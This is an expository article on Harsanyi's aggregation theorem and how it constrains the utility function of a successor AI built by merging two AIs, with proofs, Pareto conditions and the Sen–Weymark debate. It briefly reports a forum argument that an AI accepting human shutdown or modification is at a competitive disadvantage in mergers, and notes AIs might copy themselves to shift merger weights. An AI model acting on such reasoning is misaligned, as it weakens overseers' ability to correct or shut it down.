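# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the utility function of a merged AI

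## Utility functions, lotteries and the proposal to merge two AIs

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in decision theory and welfare economics about how a group's preferences relate to those of its members. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 as part of a case for utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Roughly, if the members and the group all choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group shares any preference that all its members share, then the group's choices maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

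Writers on advanced AI have since found a second use for the theorem. Two AI systems with different goals might do better to build one successor and hand it everything they control than to keep bargaining or fighting. If the theorem applies to that successor, it determines the general form of the successor's goals, even when little else about the successor is known.

The parties to the merger are the original systems, and the successor, or merged AI, is the single agent they build. The parties need not be AIs. Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) poses the same problem for two nations that might jointly deploy one very powerful AI system, and for a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting commands.

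### Utility functions

The parties can seldom be certain what a new agent will achieve, so they have to compare lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each; a certain outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome in such a way that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. To find the expected number, or expected utility, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results:

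EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

An agent whose choices among lotteries fit some function of this kind is an expected-utility maximizer.

A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to choose between risky options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry without one is best, staying dry with one comes next, and getting wet is worst. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the better choice changes although the ranking does not. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities, and something in the agent's preferences has to determine them.

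In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that preferences over lotteries do determine them, provided that those preferences satisfy four axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the axioms in roughly this way:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
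- Transitivity: an agent that likes lottery A no less than lottery B, and B no less than lottery C, also likes A no less than C.
- Continuity: if a first lottery is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

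Mixing two lotteries means choosing at random which one to run. The agent treats the mixture as a single lottery that gives each outcome the same overall probability.

Independence is the axiom that economists who reject expected utility most often give up. To illustrate it, suppose that someone prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts, and must choose between two coin flips. Both give a coconut on tails, but on heads one gives a banana and the other a strawberry. Independence requires the person to prefer the flip with the banana. The usual defence is that the choice makes no difference on tails and the banana is better on heads, so there is no reason to choose the strawberry flip.

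*Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a short proof of the theorem for a finite number of outcomes, which shows where the utilities come from. It first ranks the outcomes from worst to best. By continuity, each outcome in between has a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and playing a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst. This p is the outcome's utility. Independence allows each outcome in any lottery to be replaced with its matching best-or-worst lottery. The result is a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

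Hänni stresses that whether an agent has a utility function depends only on its behaviour, so an agent can satisfy the axioms without having any concept of utility. This proof assumes nothing about happiness or the agent's inner workings, and it can apply to an AI that cares only about paperclips as well as to a person.

The proof gave the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, but any two numbers would have worked as long as the best outcome got the higher one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, just as Celsius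 and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. No other function does, so preferences determine everything about a utility function except its zero point and unit.

This makes it hard to add up the utilities of two agents. Two travellers could agree on everything above, including the 3/4, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. We can't tell from their preferences alone whose unit is bigger. A weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ is therefore meaningful only once each party has a definite scale, and the weights depend on the scales. If all of the first party's numbers double, its weight has to halve for the sum to lead to the same choices. The zero points don't matter, since adding a constant to u₁ changes the total by the same amount for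 every outcome.

### Trade or merge

The proposal to merge two AIs goes back at least to 16 July 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai sent a short message titled *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Dai (2008) began with corporations, which can cooperate by trading or merging, and treated the choice as one between different overhead costs. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each has information that the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that owners bear when the people who run a firm for them pursue their own ends.

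Dai argued that AIs need not face recurring agency costs. Two AIs create a third that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and they transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They need to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will maximize the function they agreed on. After that they have no employee to supervise and no contract to enforce, whereas two AIs that trade keep incurring the costs of trade. Dai also thought it much easier to check an AI while building it than to prove what source code an existing AI is running.

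Dai concluded from this that perhaps any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton, one agent without rivals, which maximizes a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might get the same result if each adopts the common utility function. Somebody, such as a trusted third party, must verify and enforce that bargain, so Dai noted that the process might stall when only two blocs remain and no third party is left. He also anticipated the objection that intelligence is more than maximizing something, a view he had himself defended. He replied that an intelligence may first satisfy whatever goals do not fit that description, such as answering philosophical questions, and that its work on the remaining goals then counts as optimization.

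The message gives no estimate of any of these costs, and its claim that a jointly built AI would be easy to verify is a conjecture. The idea reappears in a later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which treats easy coordination among AIs, for example by merger, as likely and draws two consequences. AIs that can combine their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which weakens the case for the economist Robin Hanson's hope that robots will respect human property because one law governs everybody. And an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with an AI that does not, so this kind of safety feature might put it at a competitive disadvantage.

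### A paperclip AI and a staple AI

Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a second message to the same list, supplied a pair of parties for thinking about such a deal. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other wants to turn it into staples. In Dai's version each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, for instance if they fight a war that devastates them or if each converts exactly half. A version with a little more room for compromise has four outcomes:

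| Outcome | Paperclip AI's utility | Staple AI's utility |
|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 1 | 0 |
| All staples | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed universe | m | m |
| Ruin | 0 | 0 |

The number m is 0.7 unless another value is given. This means that each AI is indifferent between getting the mixed universe for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of its favourite universe and a 30% chance of ruin. If the mixed universe is half paperclips and half staples, m would be 0.5 for an AI that valued every paperclip equally, so 0.7 describes an AI that values the first half of the paperclips more than the second. Dai's 60% threshold corresponds to m = 0. The zeros in the table mean that the paperclip AI regards a universe full of staples as no better than a ruined one, and the staple AI regards a universe full of paperclips the same way. Both scales run from 0 to 1 by convention, which does not imply that the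 two AIs care equally much.

If the two AIs merge as Dai proposed, their conflict over what to make becomes a conflict over the choice of weights. With equal weights of one half, the successor assigns utility 0.5 to all paperclips, 0.5 to all staples, 0.7 to the mixed universe and 0 to ruin, so it makes the mixed universe. With weights of 0.8 for the paperclip AI and 0.2 for the staple AI, it assigns 0.8 to all paperclips and still 0.7 to the mixed universe, so it makes only paperclips.

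### The feasible set and its frontier

A graph can show the possible bargains, with the paperclip AI's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the staple AI's on the vertical axis. Every lottery is then a point. All paperclips is (1, 0), all staples is (0, 1), ruin is (0, 0), and the mixed universe is (0.7, 0.7). A move to the right is a gain for the paperclip AI, and a move upward is a gain for the staple AI.

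The feasible set consists of all the combinations of expected utilities that the successor could bring about. Without lotteries, the set would be four isolated points. Flipping a fair coin between all paperclips and all staples gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, and the point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A coin that picks paperclips four times in five gives (0.8, 0.2), on the same line. Lotteries over all four outcomes fill the four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1).

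A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The four-sided figure is convex, but the four isolated points are not. Critch obtains convexity in the same way for policies, which are complete rules for how a machine will act. He assumes that the machine can generate a random number before it receives any input and use it to choose permanently between two policies.

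An outcome or lottery is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. When m is 0.7, the fair coin between paperclips and staples is not efficient, because the mixed universe gives both parties 0.7 instead of 0.5. The mixed universe is efficient. The frontier is the efficient part of the feasible set, and here it consists of two straight edges, from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.7) and from (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 1). The successor can reach (0.85, 0.35), the midpoint of the first edge, by flipping a fair coin between all paperclips and the mixed universe.

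Efficiency is a weak requirement that does not include fairness. The all-paperclips outcome is efficient even though the staple AI gets nothing. Critch points out that a machine that maximizes one nation's utility without regard for the other's is also Pareto optimal, and that nobody would expect the two nations to agree on it. His formal definition is slightly more lenient than the one above, since it excludes a policy only if some alternative is better for both parties. If a fifth outcome existed at (1, 0.2), the all-paperclips outcome would still meet Critch's definition but not the stricter one, because the staple AI could gain without the paperclip AI losing anything.

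### Must the successor maximize a weighted sum?

In *trade or merge?* Dai took it for granted that a merged AI would maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI should combine the preferences of all people (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is one proposal for doing that), reaches the same conclusion from Harsanyi's theorem, because an AI that combines preferences in any other way can end up making a choice that is bad for everyone. Within two months Dai had second thoughts. His September message argues that the weighted sum is not required, since the paperclip AI and the staple AI may each refuse to merge into an expected-utility maximizer and yet agree on a successor that leaves the choice between their goals to chance. Dai's July proposal also averaged the parties' probabilities,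 and his September message describes a case in which two AIs with different beliefs would turn such a merger down. Critch later proved that when beliefs differ, a successor with fixed weights can be worse for one party, and no better for the other, than a policy that amounts to a bet between them.

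## The argument from unanimity: Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for the weighted sum starts from cases in which the parties agree. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, imagined an observer who ranks social arrangements from a moral point of view and is indifferent between two arrangements whenever everyone in the society is. In a merger, the parties correspond to the members of society and the successor corresponds to the observer.

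### The theorem

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give an exact modern statement. In terms of a merger, it has three conditions:

- Each party's preferences over a set of lotteries satisfy the four axioms of expected utility.
- The successor's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the successor is also indifferent between them. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

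Choose any utility function for each party, u₁ to uₙ, and any utility function v for the successor, and write u₁(L) for the first party's expected utility from lottery L. Then there are fixed numbers w₁, …, wₙ and b such that, for every lottery L,

v(L) = w₁·u₁(L) + w₂·u₂(L) + … + wₙ·uₙ(L) + b

The constant b does not affect the successor's choices. If ruin has utility 0 for the successor and all the parties, b is 0.

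The theorem requires the parties and the successor to rank the same lotteries, so they must agree on all probabilities. A 60% chance of paperclips, for example, has to be a 60% chance for everybody. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that the theorem does not extend well to the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which agents have their own subjective probabilities, and that economists treat this framework as standard.

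Pareto indifference, by contrast, seems weak because it applies only to pairs of lotteries between which no party has a preference. Yet the theorem uses it to determine how the successor trades one party's gains against another's losses. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin decides between the mixed universe and ruin, so that the paperclip AI and the staple AI do well together or badly together. In a second lottery, the coin decides which AI gets a 70% chance of its favourite universe, with ruin otherwise, so that at most one of them does well. Each AI has an expected utility of 0.35 in both lotteries, and neither cares whether the other does well at the same time. Both are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so the successor must be too.

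This determines the value of the mixed universe to the successor. If the successor assigns 0.5 to each pure outcome and 0 to ruin, the gamble in which at most one AI does well is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to it, whichever way the coin lands. The gamble between the mixed universe and ruin must also be worth 0.35, so the mixed universe must be worth 0.7, which is the sum of the two AIs' utilities, each weighted by one half. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base their proof of the theorem on a similar comparison, with two people who receive fruit.

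### The proof

The general proof has three steps. Two parties are enough to show how it works.

Step 1 uses Pareto indifference. Each lottery L gives the parties a pair of expected utilities, (u₁(L), u₂(L)), which is a point on the graph from the previous section. If two lotteries give the same point, both parties are indifferent between them, so the successor is too, and v has the same value for both. The successor's utility therefore depends only on the point, which means there is a function W such that v(L) = W(u₁(L), u₂(L)) for every lottery L.

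Step 2 uses the fact that expected utility respects mixing. Suppose that lottery L has the point x and lottery M has the point y, and run L with probability p and M with probability 1 − p. Each party's expected utility from the mixture is p times its utility from L plus 1 − p times its utility from M, so the mixture's point is px + (1 − p)y. As in the previous section, mixing makes the set of points convex. The successor is also an expected-utility maximizer, which means that its utility from the mixture is p·v(L) + (1 − p)·v(M). Together these give

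W(px + (1 − p)y) = p·W(x) + (1 − p)·W(y)

Step 3 is to show that a function with this property on a convex set is affine, meaning that it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Take three lotteries whose points do not lie on one line, such as ruin at (0, 0), all paperclips at (1, 0) and all staples at (0, 1). Exactly one choice of w₁, w₂ and b makes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b equal to W at these points. Let D be W minus this function. D is 0 at the three points and respects mixing, so it is 0 everywhere in the triangle between them.

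The mixed universe, at (0.7, 0.7), is outside the triangle. But mixing it half and half with (0.25, 0.25), which is inside, gives (0.475, 0.475), which is also inside. So D is 0 at the mixture and at (0.25, 0.25), and since D respects mixing, it must also be 0 at (0.7, 0.7). The same argument works for any other point z, because a mixture of z and (0.25, 0.25) with a small enough share of z is in the triangle. W therefore equals the weighted sum everywhere, which proves the theorem.

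With more parties, the argument needs one more corner than there are parties if their utilities can vary independently. If all the points lie on a single line, two corners are enough, but then many choices of weights agree with W. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states Step 3 as a general fact about convex sets of any dimension. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, derive the whole theorem from the convexity of the set of points, so their version does not require the number of outcomes to be finite.

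Unlike the proof above, Harsanyi's own proof relied on an assumption that he did not spell out until 1992. Roughly, he assumed that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Resnik pointed out this assumption in 1983. They regard it as harmless in ethics, where one can consider situations that are merely logically possible. It would be a worse assumption for a merger, since no universe consists entirely of paperclips and also entirely of staples.

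### What goes wrong without the weighted sum

Suppose the successor again assigns 0.5 to each pure outcome and 0 to ruin, but assigns a number other than 0.7 to the mixed universe. It is still an expected-utility maximizer, since any assignment of numbers to the four outcomes defines one.

If the successor assigns the mixed universe a utility of 0.4, it prefers a coin flip between all paperclips and all staples, which it values at 0.5. But both of the AIs that built it prefer the mixed universe, which each values at 0.7, to the coin flip, which each values at 0.5.

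If the successor assigns 0.9 to the mixed universe, it makes the opposite mistake. A lottery with a 60% chance of the mixed universe and a 40% chance of ruin is then worth 0.54 to it, so it prefers the lottery to the coin flip. Both AIs would reject the lottery, because each gets 0.42 from it and 0.5 from the coin flip.

Any value except 0.7 for the mixed universe leads to a disagreement like this, though it can be small. With 0.69, the successor prefers the coin flip, worth 0.5, to a 72% chance of the mixed universe, which it values at 0.497. Each AI values that chance at 0.504, so each would lose 0.004. The theorem guarantees that a successor of another form will go against the parties in some possible choice, but it sets no lower limit on how much they lose.

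A successor can also depart from the weighted sum by caring about something that matters to neither party. Suppose it adds 0.1 to its utility if the universe is blue and not ruined. A blue mixed universe is then worth 0.8 to it and a green one 0.7. It would accept a 10% risk of ruin to get blue, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.7. Both AIs would rather have the green universe for certain. The successor should therefore be indifferent where the parties are, because an expected-utility maximizer with any real preference of its own is willing to give up some of what the parties want to satisfy it.

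### The versions of the Pareto condition and the signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone permits some terrible successors. One that maximizes u₁ − u₂ satisfies it but would rather ruin the universe than fill it with staples. One that maximizes −u₁ − u₂ also satisfies it, and prefers ruin to everything else. Both utility functions are weighted sums of u₁ and u₂, as the theorem requires, but each has at least one negative weight.

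To exclude them, the successor must follow the parties' agreed preferences as well as their shared indifference. De Meyer and Mongin worked out which requirement gives which signs:

| Condition | What it requires of the successor | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If every party is indifferent between A and B, so is the successor | Any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | If every party finds A at least as good as B, so does the successor | Non-negative |
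| Weak Pareto, with minimum agreement | If every party prefers A to B, so does the successor; and there is at least one pair of lotteries that all the parties rank strictly in the same order | Non-negative, and not all zero |
| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference holds; and if every party finds A at least as good as B, and at least one prefers A, the successor prefers A | Positive |

The running example shows how each Pareto condition restricts the signs of the weights. Going from ruin to all paperclips raises the paperclip AI's utility by 1 and leaves the staple AI's at 0, so it changes the successor's utility by w₁. Under Pareto weak preference, the successor cannot disprefer this change, so w₁ cannot be negative. Under strong Pareto, the successor must prefer it, so w₁ must be positive. Weak Pareto does not apply directly, because the staple AI gains nothing. But a lottery with a 99% chance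 of paperclips and a 1% chance of staples is better than ruin for both AIs, so 0.99w₁ + 0.01w₂ must be positive. The same argument works for any positive chance of staples, however small, so w₁ cannot be negative, though it can be 0.

De Meyer and Mongin need their minimum agreement condition because Weak Pareto doesn't constrain the successor if the parties never agree. Suppose that one party wants as many paperclips as possible, that another wants as few as possible, and that their utilities are exact opposites. No lottery is better than another for both, so a successor that cares only about the colour of the universe satisfies Weak Pareto, even though its utility is not a weighted sum of theirs. De Meyer and Mongin's counterexample has this structure. They also show that adding Pareto indifference to Weak Pareto isn't enough to guarantee non-negative weights. If one of two parties is indifferent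 between all lotteries, none is strictly better than another for both, so a successor that wants the exact opposite of what the other party wants satisfies both conditions.

Harsanyi used the indifference version in 1955, but according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he had already suggested a strong version in a footnote. The strong version is the natural one for a merger by agreement, because a party that gets a weight of zero has built a machine that would destroy all of that party's prospects for the slightest gain to somebody else. Still, positive weights give very little protection. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the successor in the running example makes only paperclips.

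Once everybody's utility scale is settled, the weights are unique if and only if no party's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Fleurbaey and Mongin state an equivalent test, that for every party there are two lotteries that it alone is not indifferent between. The paperclip AI and the staple AI pass because only the paperclip AI cares whether the outcome is ruin or all paperclips, and only the staple AI cares whether it is ruin or all staples.

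With a third AI, the weights may not be unique. Suppose the third AI already values every outcome at the average of the other two AIs' utilities, and the successor gives each of the three a weight of one third. The successor's utility function is then identical to the third AI's. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 describe it equally well, as though the third AI had all the influence, and so do weights of one half, one half and 0, as though it had none. Even the weights 1, 1 and −1 fit. Fleurbaey and Mongin give a similar three-person example, in which the successor satisfies Strong Pareto and some of the weights that describe it are negative. Strong Pareto guarantees only that some set of positive weights fits, so when the weights are not unique, it's a mistake to treat any one set as a measure of each party's influence.

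### Mennen's version for an AI that serves many people

Alex Mennen, in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, restated the theorem for a "Friendly AI" that has to combine the preferences of everyone into one utility function. He replaced Pareto indifference with conditions that he thought harder to reject:

- Every person, and the AI, satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
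- If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
- There are two choices A and B such that every person prefers A to B.

The last two axioms are Weak Pareto and minimum agreement, so De Meyer and Mongin's result applies, and the AI must maximize a weighted sum with weights that are non-negative and not all zero. Mennen himself argued by proving that his axioms imply Harsanyi's. Suppose that everybody is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. By minimum agreement, there are some C and D such that everybody prefers C to D. If we mix a small chance of C into A, and the same chance of D into B, everybody prefers the mixture with A. By Weak Pareto, the AI must prefer it too, no matter how small the chance is. But by continuity, if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the mixture with B, which is a contradiction.

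The successor that assigns 0.9 to the mixed universe illustrates this. Let A be the coin flip between the pure outcomes and B a 5/7 chance of the mixed universe, with ruin otherwise. Each AI has an expected utility of 0.5 for both gambles, while the successor values A at 0.5 and B at about 0.64. Now suppose A has a 10% chance of being replaced by the mixed universe, and B has a 10% chance of being replaced by ruin. Both AIs prefer the improved A, by 0.52 to 0.45, but the successor still prefers the worsened B, by about 0.58 to 0.54.

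Mennen considered the reply that an AI does no harm by having a preference where nobody else has one. He conceded this for a preference that only breaks ties. But if the preference is strong enough to appear in the AI's utility function, the AI will sometimes sacrifice what everybody wants in order to satisfy it.

He used the theorem mainly to argue against adding a term for equality to the AI's utility function. He argued that people value equality because they are risk averse, and that their own utility functions already include this risk aversion. In the running example, this is why the mixed universe gets 0.7 and not 0.5. A successor that raised the figure to 0.9 to reward equal treatment of the two AIs would count the benefits of compromise twice, and both AIs would be worse off. The argument is good if the AI exists to serve people's preferences. It will not persuade someone who thinks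 equality has a value of its own that can outweigh what everyone prefers.

One reader objected under Mennen's post that a strategy can be worth having even if it could lead to a bad result, and that one should ask how likely the result is and how bad it would be. Someone replied that an AI might never face a choice in which it goes against everybody, but that nobody could rely on this. The designers also can't fix the problem by adding a rule that the AI should follow unanimous preferences whenever they exist, because the AI would then no longer be an expected-utility maximizer. The reader is right that the size of the loss matters, as the successor with 0.69 shows. But if an AI will make a very large number of high-stakes choices, there is little reason to accept even small losses that benefit nobody, unless there is some other reason to prefer the other design.

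Another reader noticed that Mennen had silently assumed a fixed set of people with fixed preferences, and Mennen added the assumption to the post. If the set can change, the theorem still applies, but people then have a reason to create, destroy or modify other people to shift the total in their favour. AIs could presumably do this more easily than people, by copying themselves before the merger. A merger agreement would therefore have to specify who counts as a party before setting the weights.

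### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. The successor that makes the mixed universe and the one that makes only paperclips both satisfy its conditions. Harsanyi compared the weights to subjective probabilities. In his view, a rational moral observer has to act as if she made numerical comparisons between different people's utilities, even if the facts do not determine those comparisons, just as a rational person has to act as if she assigned probabilities to uncertain events. In a merger, the weights need not express such comparisons, since the parties could set them by bargaining.

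The weights also depend on the scales, so rescaling one utility function without adjusting its weight can undo an agreement. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI settle on weights of one half, and the staple AI then writes its utilities on a scale from 0 to 10. The successor now values all staples at 5, the mixed universe at 3.85 and all paperclips at 0.5, so it makes staples. Lowering the staple AI's weight to 0.05 restores the original agreement. The same point came up when readers of Mennen's post discussed utility monsters, beings that get far more utility out of resources than anybody else. One reader suggested multiplying the monster's utility function by a small number, which amounts to giving it a smaller weight.

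The economist Amartya Sen complained that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on the particular utility functions, whereas utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight whatever their utilities are. Mongin answered by considering a rule that must produce a ranking for every possible combination of utility functions. If the rule always satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, and if its ranking of two lotteries depends only on the parties' utilities from those two lotteries, the same weights apply in every case. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, add the condition that swapping the parties' utility levels doesn't change the ranking, and obtain equal weights.

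This works for an ethical theory that treats utility numbers as meaningful and comparable. It would be a poor rule for AIs that report their own numbers, since an AI could gain by multiplying all its utilities by ten. The parties to a single merger don't need such a rule, because they have only one set of preferences to combine and can agree on weights and scales together.

### Whether the sums measure welfare

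Harsanyi offered his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Sen denied that it was one and called it "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how to write down certain preferences. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up welfare, which they did not define by reference to risk. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices among lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they measure welfare in Bentham's sense.

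Suppose that welfare has a natural scale and that two people are each cautious about it, so that their utility is the square root of their welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this function to compare an outcome in which both have 5 units of welfare with one in which one has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is 10 in both outcomes, so a classical utilitarian is indifferent. The sum of utilities is about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one, so an observer who maximizes that sum would choose the equal outcome. This observer would be a prioritarian, someone who gives more weight to gains for those who are badly off, rather than a utilitarian.

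The economist John Weymark made a related objection. The axioms concern only which lotteries an agent prefers, and expected utility is just one convenient way to represent those preferences. If we square each party's expected utilities, the new numbers rank the lotteries in the same order. In the running example, the mixed universe then scores 0.49 for each AI, for a sum of 0.98, so all paperclips, with a sum of 1, would appear better. To describe the same successor as before, we have to add the square roots of the new numbers. Weymark concluded that the simple sum reflects a choice of notation and has no ethical significance.

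Fleurbaey and Mongin replied by bringing classical utilitarianism into the theorem. They suppose that each person has a welfare number sᵢ, and that a utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by the total s₁ + … + sₙ. Each person prefers one riskless outcome to another exactly when it gives them more welfare, but their utility function may be any increasing function of welfare, uᵢ = fᵢ(sᵢ), including a curved one. The crucial assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking of riskless outcomes can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the axioms of expected utility and Pareto indifference.

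Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the utilitarian, whose utility must be a weighted sum b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ. But it must also be some increasing function f of total welfare, since that is how the utilitarian ranks certain outcomes. So

f(s₁ + … + sₙ) = b₁·f₁(s₁) + … + bₙ·fₙ(sₙ)

Moving one unit of welfare from one person to another does not change the left side, so one term on the right must gain what another loses, at every level of welfare. If people's welfare can vary independently, this requires each term to be a straight-line function of welfare, with the same slope for everyone. Each person's utility is therefore their welfare, up to the choice of zero and unit, so any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions maximizes a weighted sum of welfare, although the weights may be unequal.

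This answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it depends heavily on the assumption about lotteries, which fails whenever people are cautious about welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, the outcomes (5, 5) and (10, 0) have the same total welfare but different sums of utilities, so no extension of the kind that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume can exist. They argue that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption, because he imposes the same conditions on every moral observer. Someone who thinks caution about welfare is reasonable can reject it and conclude that a classical utilitarian will sometimes go against everyone's preferences. For example, a utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare prefers a coin flip between (11, 0) and (0, 11) to (5, 5) for certain, while both people prefer (5, 5).

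The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives another defense of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi had no definite quantity to confuse with utility. On her view, he chose one reasonable way to make the word precise, and the dispute is about the meaning of words.

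Who is right matters little for a merger by agreement. The two AIs want a successor that doesn't go against both of them, whether or not it does the most good, and that depends only on their preferences among lotteries. The paperclip AI may have no welfare at all. If it does, and is cautious about risking it, a successor that added up welfare could make the same mistake as the utilitarian with the coin flip, and both AIs would object. Weymark's observation about notation is correct but makes no difference here, since a successor that adds up utilities makes the same choices as one that adds up the square roots of squared utilities.

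Sen's doubts still apply to claims about fairness. Equal weights are no evidence that the successor cares equally about the two AIs, since the units of their utility functions are not comparable. Parties that bargain for themselves can accept this, since each can judge the deal by its own expected utility. The problem is harder for the AI in Mennen's post, which is supposed to serve people who never negotiated. Someone has to choose the weights for them, and that choice needs an ethical argument that the theorem does not supply.

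## The argument from efficiency: the frontier and its supporting line

The unanimity proof assumes that the successor maximizes expected utility. A second argument for the weighted sum works without that assumption. The parties must still be expected-utility maximizers, but the successor may follow any rules, as long as its conduct as a whole is Pareto-efficient. If the feasible set is convex, there are then weights for which no available alternative would have given a higher weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

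*A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) applies the argument to a single person who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization, and has no settled way of trading them off. Nisan notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes a utility function for the whole, whereas this argument derives one. The mathematics is the same whether the competing values belong to one person or to several AIs.

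### A line that touches the feasible set

On the graph of the two AIs' expected utilities, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The line falls at 45 degrees when the weights are equal and more steeply when the paperclip AI has the larger weight. Sliding the line up and to the right raises the sum, so a successor with those weights chooses the last feasible point the line touches before it leaves the feasible set. This is why equal weights led to the mixed universe earlier, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 led to all paperclips.

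The argument from efficiency runs in the other direction, from an efficient point to a line through it that has the whole feasible set on one side. The slope of this supporting line gives the weights. If the line falls by k units for every unit to the right, the paperclip AI's weight is k times the staple AI's.

The mixed universe is a corner of the frontier, so many lines support it. The paperclip AI can have any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest going to the staple AI. At (0.85, 0.35), halfway along the edge between the mixed universe and all paperclips, the only supporting line is the one along the edge, which gives the paperclip AI a weight of 0.7 and the staple AI a weight of 0.3. Every other point on the edge is also optimal under those weights.

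### The theorem, and a proof for two parties

The supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees that such a line exists. For any point on the boundary of a convex set, some hyperplane passes through the point and has the whole set on one side. A hyperplane is the set of points at which some weighted sum of the coordinates has a fixed value, so it is a line when there are two parties and a plane when there are three. If the point is efficient, at least one supporting hyperplane has no negative weights.

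For two parties, the proof needs only arithmetic about exchange rates. Let P be an efficient point, and think of every other feasible point as a trade away from P. For each trade that hurts the paperclip AI and helps the staple AI, let r be the amount the staple AI gains per unit the paperclip AI loses. For each trade that does the reverse, let s be the amount the staple AI loses per unit the paperclip AI gains. The remaining points are worse for at least one AI and better for neither, so they can't lie above a downward-sloping line through P.

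Now suppose that some r is larger than some s. The successor could mix the two trades in proportions that keep the paperclip AI's expected utility at its level at P. For each unit that the paperclip AI loses in one trade and regains in the other, the staple AI gains r and loses s, so it ends up better off. Since the feasible set is convex, the mixture is feasible, which contradicts the efficiency of P.

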